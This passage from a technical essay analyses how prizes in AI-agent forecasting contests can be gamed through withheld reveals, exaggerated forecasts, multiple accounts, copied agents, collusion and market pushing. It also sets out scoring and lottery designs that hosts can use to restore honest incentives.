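4. It submits only the hash before the deadline. A public blockchain records the hash and when it arrived.
5. After the deadline, the agent publishes its forecasts and the salt. A program on the blockchain computes the hash again and accepts the forecasts only if the result matches.
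6. Once the markets have resolved, the program calculates the scores.

Without the salt, anyone could guess the forecasts. A single forecast has only 10,001 possible values, and a computer can hash all of them in well under a second. Seven forecasts have far more combinations, but a rival can narrow them down. If the agent uses whole percentages and stays within ten points of each market price, there are only 21⁷ combinations (about 1.8 billion), which a graphics card can check within minutes. A salt of 32 random bytes has about 10⁷⁷ possible values, far too many to try. The agent needs a new salt for every round because publishing the forecasts also reveals the old one.

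The hash should also include the entrant's identity. Otherwise, a rival could submit a copy of another entrant's hash, wait for that entrant to publish the forecasts and the salt, and then publish the same forecasts and salt. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov's formula covers only the round, the forecasts and the salt, so an arena that uses it needs another safeguard, such as rejecting duplicate hashes.

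A matching hash proves that the forecast existed before the deadline and that nobody has changed it since. It doesn't show who or what made the forecast, because the hash of a person's guess would also match. It also doesn't show that the event was still undecided at the deadline.

### Forecasts that an entrant never reveals

Commit-reveal also creates a way to cheat. An entrant can check the news after the deadline and withhold a forecast that has turned out badly. If the scorer ignores unrevealed forecasts, the entrant's average will include only the good ones.

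Treating an unrevealed forecast as 0.5 doesn't solve the problem, because an entrant can still limit the loss on any question to 0.25 by not revealing the forecast. Suppose an event has a 60% chance of happening. An honest forecast of 0.60 has an expected Brier score of 0.24. An entrant who seals a forecast of 1 and reveals it only if the event happens has a 60% chance of scoring 0 and a 40% chance of scoring 0.25, for an expected score of 0.10. The same rule is much safer for an agent that misses the original deadline, because nobody knows the outcome yet.

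An unrevealed forecast should therefore get the worst possible Brier score, 1, so that revealing is never worse than staying silent. This is harsh on an honest entrant whose computer fails, since missing one round of seven questions out of 350 would worsen their average score from 0.150 to 0.167. The host can reduce this risk by allowing several hours for the reveal and letting entrants use another service to send it. The reveal period should still end before the outcomes are likely to be known.

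Foresight Arena makes withholding less useful by using one hash for all seven forecasts in a round, so an entrant who hides one bad forecast also gives up the other six.

### Commit-reveal or a timestamped log

The example arena could use a simpler method. Its host runs the agents and receives each forecast directly, so it can store each one in a private log with its arrival time. Rivals can't see the forecasts, and entrants can't withhold or forget to reveal them. But everyone has to trust the host not to change or leak the log.

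The host can reduce that need for trust by sealing the log. At each deadline, it publishes one hash of a file that contains all 300 forecasts and a salt, and shows each entrant their own forecast. After the question resolves, it publishes the file. Anyone can then check that the file matches the hash and recalculate the ranking, and entrants can confirm that the file contains their own forecasts.

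If entrants run their own agents, commit-reveal stops the host from reading forecasts before the deadline and passing them to a friend, which a sealed log cannot do. A host that runs the agents itself sees every forecast anyway, so in that case commit-reveal adds little to a sealed log.

A sealed log is probably enough for most arenas, since entrants already rely on the host to choose the questions and pay the prizes. Commit-reveal is easier to justify when entrants want to use their record to sell their forecasts, or when the host enters its own bots, as Metaculus does.

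## How valid forecasts can game the ranking

An agent can report a forecast that its entrant doesn't believe, even if it stays inside its sandbox, submits on time and has no access to the outcome. The parser will accept the forecast, and the logs will look normal. Whether entrants gain from such forecasts depends on how the host turns scores into prizes.

### Why honesty gives the best expected score

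Suppose an entrant believes that an event has probability q and reports p. The Brier score will be (1 − p)² if the event happens and p² if it doesn't, so the entrant's expected score is:

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = p² − 2pq + q = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The entrant's report does not affect the term q(1 − q). The term (p − q)² is zero when p = q and positive otherwise, so an honest report gives the lowest expected score. Statisticians call such a scoring rule "proper". An entrant who believes the probability is 0.60 expects a score of 0.24 from reporting 0.60, 0.25 from reporting 0.70 and 0.33 from reporting 0.90.

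CrunchDAO pays only the top ten entrants in the Numinous competition, so an entrant who wants the money has to finish ahead of others, and an honest forecast is not always the best way to do that. CrunchDAO tells entrants that "no gaming is possible" because the Brier score is proper. That would be true if entrants only wanted the lowest expected score.

### Why prizes for rank reward exaggeration

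Suppose eleven entrants compete for a single prize on one question, and all believe the event has a 0.60 probability. If they all report 0.60, they tie, and each has a 1 in 11 chance (about 9%) of winning the draw.

Now suppose the eleventh entrant reports 0.61 instead. This entrant wins outright if the event happens, scoring 0.1521 against everyone else's 0.1600, and loses if it doesn't. The change raises the entrant's chance of winning from 9% to 60% and worsens its expected Brier score by only (0.61 − 0.60)² = 0.0001.

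The other ten can respond by reporting 0.62 or more, and reports can keep rising this way. But if ten entrants reach 1, the eleventh can report 0.99 and win alone if the event doesn't happen, which has a 40% chance. The best report depends on what rivals will do, so entrants have a reason to spend their time predicting each other's reports.

*Probability Elicitation, Scoring Rules, and Competition Among Forecasters* (Lichtendahl and Winkler, 2007) found that a forecaster who wants to beat a rival should typically exaggerate towards 0 or 1. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with two forecasters who believe the probability of an event is 0.8 and 0.9 respectively. If both report honestly, the first forecaster wins only if the event doesn't happen, which that forecaster believes has a 20% chance. If the first forecaster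 instead reports anything above 0.9, they win if the event happens, which they believe has an 80% chance.

Contestants do this in practice. Andrew Landgraf won the 2017 college basketball contest on Kaggle, a platform for machine-learning competitions. Landgraf modelled both the games and the forecasts that rivals were likely to submit, then searched for the submission with the best chance of finishing in the top five.

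Changing the scoring formula can't fully solve the problem. Witkowski and colleagues prove that no contest without a random element can always make honest reporting strictly better than every alternative. If rivals' forecasts are fixed, such a contest has a finite number of possible results. An entrant can report infinitely many probabilities, so many different reports must give the same chance of winning.

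A host can't easily ban exaggeration either, even if it reads every prompt, because an instruction to move each forecast away from 0.5 could be a gamble or a legitimate correction for a model that is too cautious.

Some exaggeration may help a host that only wants a good combined forecast, though it has no such benefit for the individual ranking. Witkowski and colleagues cite a theoretical result in which a simple average of gamed forecasts was more accurate than one of honest forecasts. They add that there are better methods of combining forecasts that can take advantage of honest reports.

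### How far more questions help

Exaggerated forecasts can win by luck, but this becomes less likely as the number of questions grows. *A Prediction Tournament Paradox* (Aldous, 2019) considers 100 questions, each with a true probability of 0.5. A perfect forecaster always answers 0.5 and gets a total Brier score of exactly 25. Someone who answers 0.4 or 0.6 at random averages 26, a worse score, but has about a 15% chance of beating the perfect forecaster. Over 400 questions, that chance falls to about 2%.

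Even a 2% chance of beating the perfect forecaster matters in a large field. If 299 rivals each answered 0.4 or 0.6 at random on 400 questions, about six would do so. Honest mistakes have the same effect, so this can happen without anyone gaming the contest.

Aldous also simulated tournaments with 300 contestants and 100 questions of varying difficulty. When the contestants' typical errors ranged from 0 to 0.3, the winner was most often around the 100th most accurate, and the very best never won. Better forecasters won more often when everyone's errors were larger. Aldous assumed that contestants make independent errors. AI agents often share models and news sources, so they will tend to make the same mistakes, which probably weakens the effect.

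A trailing entrant can deliberately make its score depend more on luck. Suppose its average score is 0.006 short of a prize. Its honest forecasts are all 0.30 or 0.70, and it moves each of them by 0.08. This worsens its expected average by 0.08² = 0.0064, but the actual result may be better or worse than that. According to a formula that Nechepurenko and Shuvalov derive, the change in score on each question has variance 4q(1 − q) × 0.08², where q is the probability of the event. If the questions are independent, the gamble makes up the missing 0.006 about 14% of the time over 40 questions, but only about 0.04% of the time over 400.

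A gamble's chance of success depends on how many questions remain. An entrant who is 0.0006 behind over a 400-question season, with 40 questions to go, must gain an average of 0.006 on those 40, which gives the same 14% chance. Related questions also make gambling easier. If 40 questions all depend on one election, an entrant can bet on a single candidate throughout, and the 40 questions protect the ranking little more than one would.

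The host can make late gambles harder by freezing prompts for the whole season and hiding the standings near the end. *Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions* (Monroe, Thilagar and colleagues, 2025) also suggests limiting what a leaderboard reveals, because contestants have the strongest reasons to misreport when they know they are far ahead or far behind.

A leader who is far ahead may gain by reporting probabilities closer to 0.5. Monroe and colleagues show that honesty isn't always the best strategy in a contest for first place, however many questions there are, although Aldous wrote that it is best "in the long run". In their example, one forecaster knows whether each event has a probability of 0.9 or 0.1, while the others know nothing and answer 0.5. If the informed forecaster reports 0.9 and 0.1, the others win when more than 30% of the events go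 against those forecasts. Reporting 0.7 and 0.3 instead raises that threshold to 40%.

This hedging protects the lead but makes the forecasts less accurate. With 32 questions, an honest leader would already win about 99.9% of the time, so hedging adds almost nothing to the chance of winning. But anyone relying on the leader's forecasts would see 0.7 when the leader knew the probability was 0.9. A host that sells forecasts, as Numinous does, should worry about this more than one that only wants to identify the best forecaster.

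Monroe and colleagues also prove that two evenly matched forecasters will report nearly honestly if each has a realistic chance of winning and neither can predict the other's forecasts well. They expect honesty to weaken in larger fields because each entrant has to beat the luckiest of many rivals.

### Missing forecasts and market prices in CrunchDAO's rules

CrunchDAO gives a missing forecast a score of 0.25, which removes the usual reason to skip hard questions. Lower scores are better, and an entrant who honestly forecasts a probability of q expects a score of q(1 − q). This equals 0.25 − (q − 0.5)², which is never above 0.25. For example, an entrant who believes the probability is 0.60 expects 0.24 from answering and 0.25 from skipping.

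However, entrants in this competition pay for their own model calls. If an entrant expects research to lead to a forecast of about 0.55, answering improves the expected score by only 0.0025, which may not be worth a dollar. Infinite Games, a network that also scores forecasts by the Brier rule, gives a missing forecast the worst possible score. That prevents entrants from saving money by skipping questions, but 20 failed runs out of 400 would worsen an honest entrant's average from 0.150 to about 0.193, compared with 0.155 under this competition's rule.

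CrunchDAO clips forecasts at 0.01 and 0.99, which worsens the expected score of an entrant who believes the probability is 0.001 by less than 0.0001. Clipping has almost no effect on exaggeration, since an entrant can still raise a forecast from 0.60 to 0.99. It also leaves entrants no reason to distinguish a 1 in 100 chance from a 1 in 1,000 chance, a difference that a buyer of the forecasts might want to know.

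CrunchDAO says that Numinous scores intermediate forecasts on slow geopolitical questions against Polymarket's prices. If the score is the squared distance from the price, entrants do best by reporting the price they expect, even if they think it is wrong. Suppose an entrant believes the probability is 0.30 but expects the market to stay at 0.50. If it does, reporting 0.30 brings a penalty of 0.04, and reporting 0.50 brings none. Entrants get no credit on intermediate forecasts for being right when the traders are wrong.

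Grades for written reasoning can distort forecasts too. In the Signal track, whose ranking decides the prizes, they account for 20 of the 65 points of weight. One of the five grading criteria is how well the reasoning leads to the final probability. If moderate forecasts are easier to justify, an entrant may gain more from a better grade than it loses in Brier score by moving a forecast from 0.90 to 0.80. The combined score would then not be proper, even though the Brier score is.

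CrunchDAO ranks agents once they have 200 scored events and counts only the latest 600. An average over 200 events varies about 1.7 times as much as one over 600, so a newcomer who gambles has a better chance of reaching the top ten than an established entrant who does the same.

### The Prophet Hacks formula

Prophet Arena published this formula for the forecasting track of its hackathon:

total score = (team average Brier − market average Brier) × completion rate

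A team's total had to be above zero to win. On the usual Brier score, where lower is better, only a team that did worse than the market could meet this condition, and a team that confidently gave the wrong answer to every question would win.

The organisers can't have intended that. They may have printed the two averages in the wrong order, or they may have meant an inverted Brier score, on which higher is better. Sapience's *Join our inaugural agent-building hackathon*, for example, specifies an inverted score for its forecasting agents. Prophet Arena's *How We Score & Rank LLMs in Prediction Markets* gives the Brier score as its default measure, but doesn't settle which version the hackathon used. In terms of the usual Brier score, either correction gives (market average − team average) × completion rate.

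Prophet Arena's rules also leave open which questions the market average covers. Let N be the number of questions, and let mᵢ and tᵢ be the market's and the team's Brier scores on question i. If the market average covers only the questions the team answered, the total simplifies to:

(1/N) × sum of (mᵢ − tᵢ) over answered questions

A skipped question then adds zero, as if the team had copied the market price. Teams lose nothing by answering only the questions where they think they know better than the market.

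If the market average M covers all the questions, the total becomes:

(1/N) × sum of (M − tᵢ) over answered questions

Now a team should skip every question on which it expects to score worse than M, even if it could beat the market there. Suppose the market's Brier score is 0.01 on each of 50 easy questions and 0.25 on each of 50 hard ones, for an average of 0.13. The table compares four strategies.

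| Strategy | Market average covers answered questions | Market average covers all questions |
|---|---|---|
| Copy the market on all 100 questions | 0 | 0 |
| Copy the market on the easy 50 and skip the rest | 0 | (0.13 − 0.01) × 0.5 = 0.06 |
| Copy the market on the hard 50 and skip the rest | 0 | (0.13 − 0.25) × 0.5 = −0.06 |
| Answer everything and beat the market by 0.02 on average | 0.02 | 0.02 |

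Under the second reading, a team with no forecasting ability gets three times the score of one that beats the market. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov expect true edges over a busy market to be only about 0.01 to 0.03, so honest teams could hardly compete. With M at 0.13, a team does better to skip any question to which it gives a probability between about 0.15 and 0.85, even though a good forecast would be most useful on those questions.

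Teams did think about the completion rate. *Brier Patch*, the project page of one entry, describes an agent that starts from market prices and departs from them only for a specific reason. Its makers considered a crashed request as harmful as a wrong prediction. Under the first reading, a crash does much less harm. If the agent's expected edge on a question is 0.02, a crash loses 0.02 before dividing by N. If the market prices an event at 0.60, the agent forecasts 0.95, and the event doesn't happen, the agent loses about 0.54.

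A host can avoid the problem by comparing the team with the market on the same questions and requiring forecasts on, say, 95% of them. The host should not treat a positive total score relative to the market as proof of skill. A team could copy every market price except one, and report 0.61 where the market price is 0.60. If the true probability is 60%, the team has a 60% chance of a positive total.

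Many questions are needed to show reliably that an agent has an edge. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov calculate that detecting a true edge of 0.02 takes about 350 forecasts if the agent typically differs from the market by 0.15. They allow a 5% risk of a false alarm and a 20% risk of missing the edge. Detecting an edge of 0.01 takes about 1,400 forecasts, or three and a half seasons of the example arena.

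### Ranking agents by profit

The hackathon's other track ranked trading agents. According to Prophet Hacks, each agent started with a $10,000 paper portfolio and traded for two weeks. Prophet Arena ranked the agents on several measures, including profit and the Sharpe ratio (average return relative to how much returns vary), and added up each agent's ranks. To win, an agent also had to make a profit and complete at least 14 trades.

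Ranking by profit alone would reward reckless bets. An agent could spend nearly all its money on a contract priced at 0.10 and make 13 tiny trades to meet the minimum number of trades. If the price is fair, the agent's expected profit is zero, but it has a 10% chance of turning $10,000 into almost $100,000. If 50 agents did this on unrelated events, at least one would almost certainly succeed and finish far ahead of a skilled trader who made 20%.

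The Sharpe ratio makes that bet less attractive, but an agent can still game it by dividing its money among 14 unrelated contracts priced at 0.97. If the prices are fair, there is a 65% chance that all 14 pay out, giving a steady return of about 3% and an excellent Sharpe ratio. The expected profit is again zero, but the losses usually don't appear within two weeks.

Nechepurenko and Shuvalov object that profit reflects timing, bet size and appetite for risk as well as forecasting ability. They cite Prediction Arena, a study in which six leading models traded real money for 57 days. All six lost between 16% and 30.8% on the exchange Kalshi, while losses on Polymarket averaged 1.1%. A difference that large suggests that profit depends on much more than forecast quality.

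Profit is still worth measuring if the host wants to know whether an agent can trade. A trader has to decide when a forecast is good enough to act on and how much to risk, and the Brier score doesn't test those decisions. Prophet Hacks and Sapience both rank trading and forecasting separately, so a lucky trader can't win a forecasting prize.

### Paying for the score instead of the rank

The simplest way to restore the incentive to forecast honestly is to pay every entrant according to their Brier score. If the payment falls by a fixed amount for each point of Brier score, entrants maximise their expected payment by minimising their expected score, so the proof at the start of this section applies.

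But the differences between entrants' scores are small. Suppose the example arena has $50,000 to pay 300 entrants in proportion to 1 minus their average score. An entrant with an average of 0.150 receives about $167, and one with 0.144, who might be several places higher in the ranking, receives about $1.20 more. An agent that always answers 0.5 receives $147 for no work, which would attract people who enter many such agents.

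The host could pay only for improvement on an average score of 0.25, which would raise the difference in pay between averages of 0.150 and 0.144 to $10. But a payment can't fall below zero, so an entrant with an average near 0.25 has little to lose by gambling. Witkowski and colleagues show that dividing a fixed fund in proportion to the scores biases forecasts, because the total of the scores, which the host divides by, depends on the outcome.

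They also acknowledge good reasons for offering a few large prizes. The Netflix Prize's $1,000,000 award attracted publicity that small payments to everyone would not have, and paying one winner is cheaper and legally simpler than paying hundreds.

Metaculus adds up each forecaster's Peer scores, which measure performance relative to other forecasters, and pays in proportion to the square of the total, according to its *Introducing Simpler, Fairer Tournament Scores*. Under the previous system, one person sometimes won more than 90% of the prize money, which discouraged those who had fallen behind. In *New Tournament Scoring*, Sylvain describes the aim as a balance between rewarding the best forecasters and encouraging people to take part.

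Squaring the total still rewards some risk. A gamble that gives 0 or 190 with equal probability has a lower average (95) than a certain total of 100, but its average square is 18,050, compared with 10,000 for the certain total. The incentive to gamble is still weaker than with a top-ten cutoff, because a slightly better score always earns slightly more and nobody loses a whole prize by slipping one place.

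### Choosing the winner by lottery

A lottery can offer one large prize and still reward honesty. Kilgour and Gerchak (2004), in *Elicitation of Probabilities Using Competitive Scoring Rules*, proposed paying each forecaster according to the difference between their own score and the average of everyone else's. Witkowski and colleagues turned this into a contest called ELF, in which the difference changes a forecaster's chance of winning. With n entrants, entrant i wins with probability:

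fᵢ = 1/n + (1/n) × (Rᵢ − average R of the other entrants)

Here R is 1 minus the Brier score, so higher is better. The probabilities add up to 1, and none is negative because R always lies between 0 and 1. An entrant's own forecast affects only Rᵢ, so the forecast with the best expected Brier score also gives the best chance of winning.

In the earlier example, an entrant who reports 0.61 against ten rivals at 0.60 no longer gains anything under ELF. The chance of winning is 9.16% if the event happens and 8.98% if it doesn't, or 9.090% on average, slightly below the 9.091% the entrant would get by reporting honestly. ELF requires no assumption about how entrants feel about risk or what they believe about each other.

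When there are several questions, the host averages the probabilities and holds one draw. Honest forecasting remains the best strategy even if the questions are related, but the contest is a poor way to find the best forecaster. In the example arena, where rivals average 0.150, a perfect forecaster would have a 0.38% chance of winning, compared with 0.33% for an average one. No entrant's chance can exceed 2/n, which is 0.67% with 300 entrants.

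The second version, I-ELF, holds a separate lottery for each question and gives the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. If the questions are independent, the most accurate forecaster's chance of winning approaches 100% as the number of questions grows. Honest forecasting is the best strategy only if entrants also believe that information about one question tells them nothing about the others. Several questions about the same war or election would break this assumption. The host must also wait until all the forecasts are in before drawing any winners.

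I-ELF needs far more questions than most arenas have. In the example arena, 400 lotteries among 300 entrants would give each entrant about 1.3 wins on average. Someone with five or six wins would probably take the prize, mostly through luck. *WOMAC* (Srinivasan, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports that the number of questions ELF needs for n entrants grows as n log n, compared with log n for ordinary ranking when everyone is honest.

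*Efficient Competitions and Online Learning with Strategic Forecasters* (Frongillo, Gomez and colleagues, 2021) reduces the number of questions to the order of log n by accepting forecasts that are only approximately honest. Its contest also draws the winner at random, but the odds rise more steeply with the total score, at a rate the host must choose. Suppose one entrant outscores another by an average of 0.006 points per question over 400 questions, or 2.4 points in total. The better entrant is about 1.3 times as likely to win if each point multiplies the chance of winning by 1.1, and 14 times as likely if each point triples it. However, the steeper rate makes the contest more like an ordinary ranking, and entrants gain more by exaggerating.

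Srinivasan and colleagues know of no significant competition that has used either kind of lottery. They think one reason is that organisers don't want chance to decide the winner. An ordinary ranking also depends heavily on luck from events in the world, but a lottery visibly adds more. Entrants would also have to trust the draw, so the host should name a public source of random numbers in advance.

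WOMAC, the alternative that Srinivasan and colleagues propose, has no lottery. It compares each forecast with a weighted combination of the other entrants' forecasts instead of with the outcome. The host sets the weights using the entrants' results on the other questions. If an event with a true probability of 0.05 happens, a forecast of 0.06 gets a very poor Brier score of 0.88. But if the combined forecast is 0.04, WOMAC scores the same forecast as nearly right.

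On data from real forecasting contests, WOMAC predicted people's performance on further questions better than the usual ranking did. But Srinivasan and colleagues have not proved that honesty is the best strategy under WOMAC, and their theory assumes that entrants' errors are independent. AI agents that use the same models and news may all share a mistake. An agent that avoided it would get a worse score for disagreeing with them, even though it turned out to be right.

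## Multiple accounts, copied agents and manipulated markets

Prizes for rank also reward people who enter many times. In a Sybil attack, one party takes part under many identities. Suppose an attacker opens 100 accounts and gives each a slightly different set of guesses. One of them will probably do well by luck, and the attacker can collect its prize and abandon the other 99, while an honest entrant who gambles gets only one result.

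### What a hundred unskilled entries can gain

The size of this advantage follows from the variance formula that Nechepurenko and Shuvalov derive for Foresight Arena. Let b be the market price, p the agent's forecast and X the outcome (1 or 0). The agent's edge on one question is:

(b − X)² − (p − X)² = b² − p² − 2X(b − p)

Only X is uncertain. If the event has probability q, X has variance q(1 − q), so the edge has variance 4q(1 − q)(b − p)². An agent's edge therefore depends more on luck when its forecast is further from the price.

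The next step is an original calculation, not a published result. Suppose each entry moves every market price up or down by d at random, and the market price is exactly right (b = q). Over n questions, the entry's average edge has:

mean = −d², standard error = 2d√(q(1 − q)/n)

A typical entry therefore loses to the market, but the attacker needs only the best of N entries. On average, the best of N draws from a normal distribution lies c standard errors above the mean, where c is about 1.54 for 10 entries, 2.51 for 100 and 3.24 for 1,000. The best entry's expected edge is −d² + 2cd√(q(1 − q)/n). This is largest when d = c√(q(1 − q)/n), and it then equals:

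c²q(1 − q)/n

The table gives this edge for prices near 0.5, where luck matters most.

| Number of entries | 50 questions | 200 questions | 400 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.012 | 0.003 | 0.0015 |
| 100 | 0.031 | 0.008 | 0.004 |
| 1,000 | 0.053 | 0.013 | 0.007 |

In a 50-question contest, the best of 100 unskilled entries would look at least as good as a skilled agent with a true edge of 0.01 to 0.03. Over 400 questions, the best unskilled entry's apparent edge shrinks to 0.004, but that may still win a prize, because few forecasters even match the market.

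Scores alone may not be enough to identify such an entry. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov simulated 350 forecasts by three agents that had some knowledge of the true probabilities, and the agents' average edges were between 0.003 and 0.005. The best of 100 unskilled entries would have an expected edge of 0.0045 over the same number of questions.

Attackers can gain an edge by gambling on only some of the questions. If they copy the market on 360 questions and move only the 40 prices closest to 0.5, by 0.20 each, the best of 100 entries will have an expected edge of about 0.004. Related questions would increase that edge, to 0.016 if the 400 questions came in 100 groups of four that always resolved the same way.

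The same luck appears even when nobody cheats. In Spring 2026, Metaculus had 111 outside bots and 297 scored questions. In a field of that size, if all the questions were yes-or-no and no bot had any skill, the best bot could still show an edge of about 0.005. In a Sybil attack, one person could run all the bots and benefit from whichever one got lucky.

Nechepurenko and Shuvalov estimate that it takes about 350 forecasts to detect a true edge of 0.02, but their estimate is for a single agent that the host picked in advance. It assumes a 5% risk of a false alarm, so up to five of 100 agents with no edge would pass the test. To keep the risk that any of the 100 passes at about 5%, the host must lower the risk for each agent to 0.05%. Detecting the same edge then takes about 960 forecasts by the same formula, which is more than two seasons of the example arena.

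Nechepurenko and Shuvalov suggest that a later version of their arena might score only the markets where an agent clearly disagrees with the crowd. This could measure a single agent's skill more efficiently, but it would help a Sybil attacker. If only the 40 gambled questions counted, the best of 100 entries would have an expected edge of 0.039.

A host can get better protection by retesting the leaders on new questions. Luck doesn't carry over, so an unskilled entry that came first has an expected edge of −d² in the retest. The host must either delay the prizes for a long time or split the season into a qualifying round and a final, with only 200 questions each.

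### What a second identity costs

Most arenas limit the number of entries, but the limit works only as well as the host can tell people apart. In 2024, Metaculus allowed one bot per person or team. Its 2026 rules allow one prize-eligible bot per user, and it may inspect the code. If a user runs several bots, the host should ask which one is eligible before the season, because choosing afterwards would restore the advantage of multiple entries.

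An email address does little to show whether two accounts belong to different people. Under the 2024 instructions, forecasters could open a separate Metaculus account for their bot by adding a plus sign and some text to the Google address they already used. Metaculus relies more on penalties and checks on winners than on email addresses. Under the site's general rules, anyone who enters twice by using several email addresses, identities or devices loses all their entries, and Metaculus can ask winners for proof of identity and tax forms. It also asks bot makers for their name, their affiliation, and a LinkedIn or other social profile.

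At ten minutes each, checking ten winners takes less than two hours, while checking all 300 entrants takes 50. But by the time the host checks the winners, the fake entries have already done other damage. In the example arena, 100 extra entries cost the host $4,000 at $0.10 a run, and lucky ones may have distorted any comparison between the best bots and professional forecasters. An attacker can also get past the checks by using friends' names. Strict checks would keep out some honest people, such as those who want to stay anonymous.

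CrunchDAO allows each player two models in the Numinous competition and rewards only the better one. A player can therefore make opposite bets with the two models, but this gains very little. With prices near 0.5, the better model has an expected edge of 0.0008 over 200 events and 0.0003 over 600. Allowing a second model also lets honest players test a new idea without withdrawing a model that works. The greater risk is that someone opens 50 player accounts, which would allow them to enter 100 models.

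Foresight Arena accepts one sealed forecast per key in each round, which Nechepurenko and Shuvalov describe as "Sybil resistance without staking". A key is a pair of long numbers, and a computer can generate thousands of keys in seconds. The arena pays the transaction fees, so using many keys would cost an attacker nothing. At the rates in the paper, 100 keys taking part in 50 rounds would cost the arena about 65 POL, the blockchain's currency.

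Foresight Arena keeps permanent records, but someone who wants to sell forecasts can still run 100 keys, show customers the best record and never mention the others. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov write that an agent's record cannot be selectively reported, which is true of a single key but not of a group of keys run by the same person.

A limit per key works better if each key costs money. Some contests on the Bittensor network charge a submission fee, according to Macrocosmos' *Subnet 1 Mining*. Most honest entrants can afford a $10 fee, but an attacker submitting 100 entries would pay $1,000. If ten winners shared $5,000 equally, the attacker would need three winning entries to make a profit.

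*Deep Funding* (Yeung, Lesaege and Mehta) describes a contest to predict how a jury would value open-source software. Builders had an incentive to submit several models and collect a prize for whichever was accurate. The organisers therefore added a market in which the payout depends on accuracy and on the entrant's stake, which is money the entrant puts behind a forecast and can lose.

This changes the attacker's calculation because the attacker also pays for the entries that lose. Suppose a host pays or charges each entrant in proportion to the stake times the edge. Someone who splits $1,000 among 100 random entries is then paid or charged according to their average edge, −d², instead of the best entry's edge. A single account that staked the whole $1,000 and copied the market would do better.

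Stakes can also protect a combined forecast. Numerai, which runs prediction contests for financial data, used to calculate some payouts in its cryptocurrency contest with a combined model that gave equal weight to every submission with at least one token staked. Since February 2025 it has weighted the submissions by stake. Splitting 100 tokens across 100 accounts used to give someone 100 times the influence of staking them all from one account, but now it gives no extra influence.

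The main drawback of stakes is that they give rich entrants an advantage over skilled but poor ones. Stakes may also bring a contest closer to the legal definition of gambling. Metaculus, which admits forecasters from the age of 13, states that its competitions are tests of skill and require no payment. A host that wants students and hobbyists to take part may therefore prefer to use identity checks and more questions instead of stakes.

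### Copied agents and secret prompts

Some people enter a single agent copied from someone else. Numinous lets entrants read each other's code and has described its rewards as winner-takes-all. It borrowed both ideas from Ridges, a Bittensor contest for coding agents. When code is readable, an entrant can combine one competitor's better prompt with another's better search method.

Copying also reduces the reward for finding something new. If nine people copy the best agent and change only details, each of the ten agents has about a 10% chance of coming first. With rewards of $3,000 a day, the inventor can expect about $300 a day. Someone who foresees this may enter a different contest or wait for others to invent something. Nobody seems to have measured whether open code makes forecasting agents improve faster overall.

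CrunchDAO's rules for the Numinous competition and ClawHub's guide to the network don't mention a test for copied agents. Agentao, a dashboard for Ridges, invites entrants to build on the top agents. The organisers check the winning agent by hand for malicious code before paying, but the dashboard doesn't mention a rule against near-duplicates.

A delay before publication gives inventors some protection. An agent that cost $20,000 to develop and won $3,000 a day would recover that cost in a week. ORO's *Code Requirements*, the rules for the shopping-agent contest, combine such a delay with a ban on copying unpublished work. ORO checks code and prompts separately, so an entrant can't put a stolen prompt into a new program. Code that was already public doesn't count as stolen.

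ORO also rejects agents that are too similar to published ones. Its test compares the structure of the programs, so renaming variables, reordering functions or adding code that never runs doesn't disguise a copy. An entrant may still extend a public agent with substantial new features. The test flags people who submit one agent under several keys, but ORO otherwise treats each key as a separate participant, even when one owner controls several, so its 18-hour wait after a submission applies to each key separately.

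Such tests don't catch everyone. ORO reports that entrants disguised forbidden material with simple ciphers and concludes that determined cheaters adapt faster than detection can.

Another Bittensor contest makes copying less profitable instead of trying to detect every copy. unarbos' *ninja*, the starter package for a contest between coding agents, describes how a challenger competes with the current champion:

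1. The challenger can record a hash of the exact code on a blockchain before publishing it. Anyone who copies the published version can't show an earlier date.
2. Both agents work on the same tasks, and AI judges choose the better result for each.
3. The challenger takes the title only by winning more tasks than the champion, and the host may require an extra margin.
4. If the challenger wins, its code becomes the shared starting point for everyone.

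Requiring challengers to win by a margin would also work in a forecasting arena. Suppose the leader's probabilities are correct and near 0.5, and a copier randomly moves each of 400 forecasts up or down by 0.05. The copy has a 16% chance of beating the original, and with ten such copies, the chance that at least one beats it is 82%. If a challenger must beat the leader's score by 0.005, those chances fall to about 0.1% and 1.3%. But a rival whose forecasts also differ from the leader's by 0.05, and whose expected score is better by 0.006, would then succeed only about two times in three.

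Prompts are harder to compare than programs. A language model can rewrite a stolen prompt in almost entirely new wording while keeping its method. Many honest entrants also start from the same published template, so similar wording doesn't prove copying. The host could run both prompts on old questions with the same model and check whether their forecasts differ more than those from two runs of the same prompt. Similar forecasts would suggest copying but wouldn't prove it, because two good prompts may lead the same model to similar answers.

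It is therefore better to prevent theft by keeping prompts private until the season ends. Where everyone can choose the same model, the prompt may be all an entrant has to protect. Other researchers can't check why an agent did well while its prompt is secret, but the host can publish the winning prompts after paying the prizes if its rules said so from the start.

Near-duplicates also weaken a combined forecast. If ten agents make independent errors of about 0.10, averaging their forecasts reduces the error to about 0.03, but if the agents are copies, the error stays near 0.10. A host that sells a combined forecast, as Numinous does, then loses much of the benefit of running ten agents.

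### Entrants who work together

Ten friends who each enter one agent, and agree to make different bets and share any prize, can get the same advantage as one person with ten accounts, and all of them will pass an identity check. The best of ten unskilled entries has an expected edge of only 0.0015 over 400 questions, so a small group gains little in a long season, but the expected edge is 0.012 over 50 questions.

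Metaculus requires people who work together to submit only one bot, but teamwork is hard to define. Bot makers exchange advice in public and use the same software, which a host wouldn't want to ban. The host would do better to forbid separate entrants from coordinating forecasts on open questions or agreeing to share prizes.

A host can search for pairs of agents that bet against each other. Honest agents often make similar forecasts because they use the same models and news, but they have little reason to depart from the market price in opposite directions repeatedly. The example arena has 44,850 pairs of entrants. If their departures from the price were independent, the most opposed pair would have a correlation of only about −0.2 over 400 questions, so a pair at −0.8 deserves a closer look. A careful group can avoid detection by betting at random instead of in opposite directions, and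 it loses little by doing this once it has ten members.

An accomplice can also help by forecasting badly. Metaculus's Peer scores compare each forecaster with the others, so one terrible forecast improves the score of everyone else who answered the question. This changes the ranking only if some rivals skipped the question. Ranking entrants by their own Brier scores, as the example arena does, prevents this.

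### Pushing the market price

Attackers can also manipulate the market price that an arena uses as its benchmark. Suppose an event has a true probability of 0.60, and somebody pushes the price to 0.70 just before the host records it. A forecaster who reports 0.60 now has an expected edge of (0.70 − 0.60)² = 0.01 without having any information that wasn't already reflected in the price before the push.

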